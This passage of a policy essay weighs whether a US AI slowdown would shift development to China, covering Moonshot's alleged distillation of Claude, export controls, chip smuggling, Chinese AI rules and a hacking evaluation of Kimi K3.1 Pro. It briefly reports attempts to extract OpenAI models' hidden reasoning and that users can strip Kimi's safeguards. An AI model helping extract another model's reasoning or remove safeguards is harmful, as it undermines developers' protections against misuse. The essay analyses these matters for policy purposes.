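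The delays that people blamed on distillation safeguards are closer to what a pause would do. But safeguards cut a developer off from the answers of existing models, while a pause would only stop new models from appearing, so a pause would probably slow Chinese laboratories less at first.

Moonshot also looked for substitutes. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, it started distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy, looked for computing capacity to rent in Europe, and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. The switch to other American models is evidence that Moonshot still depended on them. But because it could switch, its response to safeguards at two companies doesn't show what would happen if every American model became harder to copy.

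Reuters' sources were few and anonymous. People at a Chinese laboratory may prefer to blame Washington rather than their own engineers for a late model, and software is often late without outside interference. The computing rule was only a week old, so almost everything reported about its effect was a forecast. That same week, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said a new design let the model match others about three to four times its size. If so, restrictions may have led the company to find a more efficient method.

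Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't settle the question either. It was 64 days behind the frontier on release, compared with 95 for Kimi K3. But Moonshot released it in October, before the computing rule took effect, and presumably did much of the training before the safeguards reached full strength. The next flagship models from Moonshot and Z.ai will be much better evidence. Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre that uses Chinese chips, while Moonshot trains on rented computers abroad. If computing power is the main constraint, Moonshot should fall further behind schedule than Z.ai.

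The accusations of distillation are also relevant to how much China depends on US models. In September, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users connected to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The same month, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 often identified itself as Claude. This is weak evidence of distillation, because the internet contains a lot of text written by Claude and a model could pick up the name there.

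Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. American laboratories use it to train smaller versions of their own models, although their terms forbid competitors from distilling those models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

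We can't decide between them by counting exchanges. If Moonshot would have needed three more months to produce the same training material without Claude, then distillation put it three months ahead of where it would otherwise be, whether it used 2 million exchanges or 23 million. McGuire, who favours cutting China off from American computing power, says distillation lets a company skip only part of the training process and the rest still takes a great deal of compute.

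### Whether China would speed up

There is hardly any direct evidence of how Chinese developers would react to an American slowdown, because American laboratories have never slowed down together. Neither the gap nor China's dependence on American technology shows how they would react.

Chinese developers could gain by winning customers from American companies. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, describes how cheap open models attract users, whose use helps developers improve the models and attract more users. People had already built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family. This process might speed up if an American rule delayed American products.

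A company needs chips to serve customers as well as to train models. Kimi K3 is free to download, but it is too large for an ordinary laptop or desktop, and McGuire says that almost all the chips suitable for running it come from American companies. If Moonshot gained a million customers, it might have to divert chips from training to serve them. Others could run the model on their own chips instead, but then Moonshot might gain few resources for its next model.

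China's government might also treat an American pause as an opportunity and give its laboratories more money and electricity, or it might feel less pressure to hurry. A useful test would be to record Chinese laboratories' planned training runs, chip orders and state funding before a US rule takes effect, and see whether they increase afterwards.

### Export controls as a test of substitution

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of machines for making them. These controls are the closest real test of whether China replaces something that America withholds. They are not a pause on AI development, but Chinese companies have had four years to respond.

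Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, says the controls strengthen its Chinese competitors. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent, and that the controls had given Chinese companies the motivation and government support to develop faster.

Market shares can mislead here, as they can for illicit tobacco. Suppose Nvidia sells 95 of every 100 AI chips in China and local companies sell 5. If the controls cut Nvidia's sales to 5 and local companies still sell 5, Nvidia's share falls from 95 to 50 percent, though no Chinese company has sold an extra chip. Chinese chipmakers have expanded, so the real case isn't that extreme.

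Production figures are more informative. A US Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. IFP estimates that one million H200s would be about four times China's own annual output, which implies that China could make the equivalent of roughly 250,000 H200s a year. If the United States had withheld all one million H200s, and China had made its own chips only because of the controls, the displacement rate would have been 250,000 divided by 1 million, or 0.25. China would have made many of those chips anyway, so the true rate for that year would be lower.

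Nvidia's argument is more plausible over a longer period. If the controls led Chinese output to double every year, the same calculation would give a rate of 0.5 a year later and 1 the year after. The controls could then have given the United States a few years of advantage but also created a lasting competitor. A study covering only the first year would not show this.

Chinese companies have also obtained American chips despite the controls. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 100,000 chips. Other Chinese companies have rented chips abroad. McGuire cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, and The New York Times reported that the company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Malaysia for Alibaba.

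Smuggling and renting weaken the controls, but they are also evidence against another part of Nvidia's argument, that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. A company that can get Nvidia's chips through Malaysia has less reason to buy Huawei's. If chips were leaking on a large scale, the controls would have restrained China less than their supporters hoped, and Chinese chipmakers would have benefited less than Nvidia feared.

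The rule of 19 November 2026 may even move computing power towards American developers. The Business Times reports that by late November, data centres in Asia were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen by 7 percent since the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. Prices can fall for other reasons, but a drop would be expected if Chinese customers were leaving.

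### What China would have done without the controls

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015. Huawei launched its Ascend 910 AI chip in 2019. As with the etching machines that SEMI asked the US government to decontrol, Chinese chip production might have grown even without American restrictions.

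China has also turned down chips that the United States was willing to sell. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. If the Chinese government wants its companies to use Chinese chips, lifting American controls may not win those customers back.

A reasonable reply is that industrial policy and export controls had a much greater effect together than industrial policy would have had alone. Before the controls, Chinese technology companies could ignore Huawei's chips because Nvidia's were better and came with familiar software. A subsidy can pay for a chip factory but can't easily make customers want its chips. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who had no better option, and whose feedback helps improve the chips.

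The controls on chipmaking machines have the opposite effect, because they make it harder for Chinese factories to meet that demand. Anyone who attributes the growth of Chinese chipmakers to "export controls" therefore has to specify which controls. Restricting chips but selling the machines would probably cause far more substitution than restricting both. Stewart also reports Epoch AI research that found China more exposed than the United States to chip supply disruptions, which suggests that American and allied suppliers can still withhold products China needs.

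Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing AI chips with other products that China subsidises but American controls do not cover, such as simpler chips for cars. If, relative to earlier trends, China's production of AI chips grew faster after October 2022 than its production of the simpler chips, that would support Nvidia's view. The comparison would be imperfect because demand for AI chips boomed after ChatGPT's release that November. Researchers could partly correct for this by subtracting the growth in AI chip production outside China.

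### Nvidia's and Anthropic's interests

In May 2025, Nvidia told investors that new controls on sales of its H20 chip to China had led to a $4.5 billion charge. That makes its complaint about lost sales credible, but it doesn't show whether competitors replaced those sales, because Nvidia could have lost the money even if no competitor made an extra chip.

Nvidia has good information about what Chinese customers buy. The most useful evidence it could publish would be a dated list of large orders that those customers moved to Huawei. If the orders moved soon after a control took effect, and customers in other countries didn't switch at the same time, the list would be much stronger evidence that the control caused the switch than a market share figure would be.

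Anthropic, which supports strict controls on chips, has the opposite interest. Its figure of 23 million exchanges comes from its own investigation, though few other organisations could have counted them, because Anthropic holds the account records. An independent auditor could check a sample without publishing customers' data. Until one does, the figure is better evidence that distillation took place than of how much it helped Moonshot.

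The companies' interests also divided them over open-weight models. In July 2026, twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed an open letter that warned the US government against "premature restrictions" on these models. They argued that restrictions would push innovation offshore and leave the field to China. Anthropic didn't sign, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had never advocated a ban. The signatories have different interests too. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, including a Chinese one, while OpenAI and Google mostly sell access to closed models that compete with open ones. The signatories' agreement despite these differences makes the warning somewhat more credible, but they might all also want to avoid a precedent for regulating models.

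McGuire replied that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models in general, and that officials were worried about Chinese ones. If he is right, the letter's prediction was about a rule that the government wasn't considering. A US ban on Chinese models would need a separate prediction, and it could well push American users towards American suppliers.

### Chinese rules and Moonshot's filtering

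Even if development does move to China, it will be moving to a country that regulates AI. Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have made companies that offer chatbots to the public responsible for what the chatbots produce. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. These rules are in some respects stricter than American ones, because a Chinese company needs official approval before it can launch.

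But the rules are strictest about political content, and a model that satisfies the censors can still help someone hack a hospital. The interim measures also exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public in mainland China. Whether China counts as an unregulated destination depends on the American rule. Chinese law might prohibit much of what a rule against deceptive chatbots would. But if the rule required ninety days of government testing for dangerous abilities, Chinese developers would be unregulated actors unless Beijing adopted something similar.

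A developer can also take precautions that no law requires. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the increase that would otherwise have occurred.

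Outside testing suggests the remaining ability is considerable. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that the model matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, in three simulated networks built to test hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do so. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Users can also remove the safeguards Moonshot built into Kimi K3.1 Pro.

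Moonshot's filtering still matters for k, the harm that a displaced unit of activity does elsewhere. Teaching a model something it never learned is harder than removing a refusal, because the user has to supply the knowledge. In the earlier example of a rule that only created paperwork, k was 3 and the break-even displacement rate was 0.33. If precautions abroad reduced k to 2, the break-even rate would rise to 0.5. But Moonshot publishes the weights of its strongest models and Anthropic does not, so k for hacking could be well above 1 even if both companies filtered their training data equally well.

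### Why China might still take the lead

The evidence on dependence gives some reason to doubt that China would race ahead, but it doesn't refute the claim. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier through four years of export controls. The gap in hacking ability, which matters more for safety than most others, was narrower in mid-2026 than in 2025. A follower 3 or 4 months behind would take the lead during a long American pause if it kept most of its usual pace.

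Open-weight models make the consequences harder to reverse. If American laboratories paused and China's best developers published stronger models, a later agreement couldn't take them back. American laboratories would also have no newer models to find and fix the software flaws the Chinese models exploited, unless the pause made an exception for defence.

Dependence may also decline. Moonshot looked for another source after each restriction, and Z.ai has started to use Chinese chips. A laboratory that would lose half its pace in 2026 might lose only a tenth in 2028. With an 8-month gap and a 12-month pause, it would end up 2 months behind in the 2026 case and 2.8 months ahead in the 2028 case. An estimate of d therefore goes out of date quickly, and anyone who relies on it should check it again before each decision.

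There is also no verified agreement to stop China from taking advantage of an American pause. Someone can accept every doubt about distillation and chips and still think a unilateral pause of a year is too risky, because the consequences of being wrong would be so serious. This argument is much weaker against a rule that delays American laboratories by a few weeks. A thirty-day testing period would shorten an American lead by about one month even if China kept its full pace, and by less if laboratories tested one model while they trained the next.

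### If both countries slow down

"Pacing the Frontier" calls on governments to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. If China has promised to slow down too, researchers can no longer use its usual pace as the counterfactual. They need to estimate how much either country could do in secret and how soon the other would notice.

Suppose the United States and China agree to pause when China is 8 months behind, but a Chinese laboratory secretly continues at full speed. If American inspectors discover this after 3 months and American laboratories resume at once, the gap will have shrunk to 5 months. If the secret project runs at only 20 percent of the normal pace, because large data centres are easy to spot, it will gain less than a month in the same time. If China started only 3 months behind, 3 months of undetected work at full speed would erase the American lead, so fast detection matters more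 when the gap is narrow.

American developers could also cheat, and they would start ahead. Chinese negotiators would want to know whether these developers were still training models privately, which public test scores can't show. Each side would need to know how many advanced chips the other had, where they were, and roughly what they were being used for.

China's reliance on American chips could make an AI agreement easier to verify, because the United States knows more about chips that its own companies design and sell. Export controls may reduce that advantage over time if they push Chinese laboratories towards domestic chips. A control that slows China now could therefore make a later agreement harder to verify, and estimates of its effect on safety should include both the slowdown and the harder verification.

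An agreement between the United States and China would also not cover developers in other countries, some of whom could start from published Chinese or American models. But they would need a great deal of compute to get further, and the United States and China could together restrict much of the supply. The displacement rate should therefore be lower for a joint slowdown than for one by the United States alone, as it was lower in the climate models when carbon prices covered more of the world's emissions.
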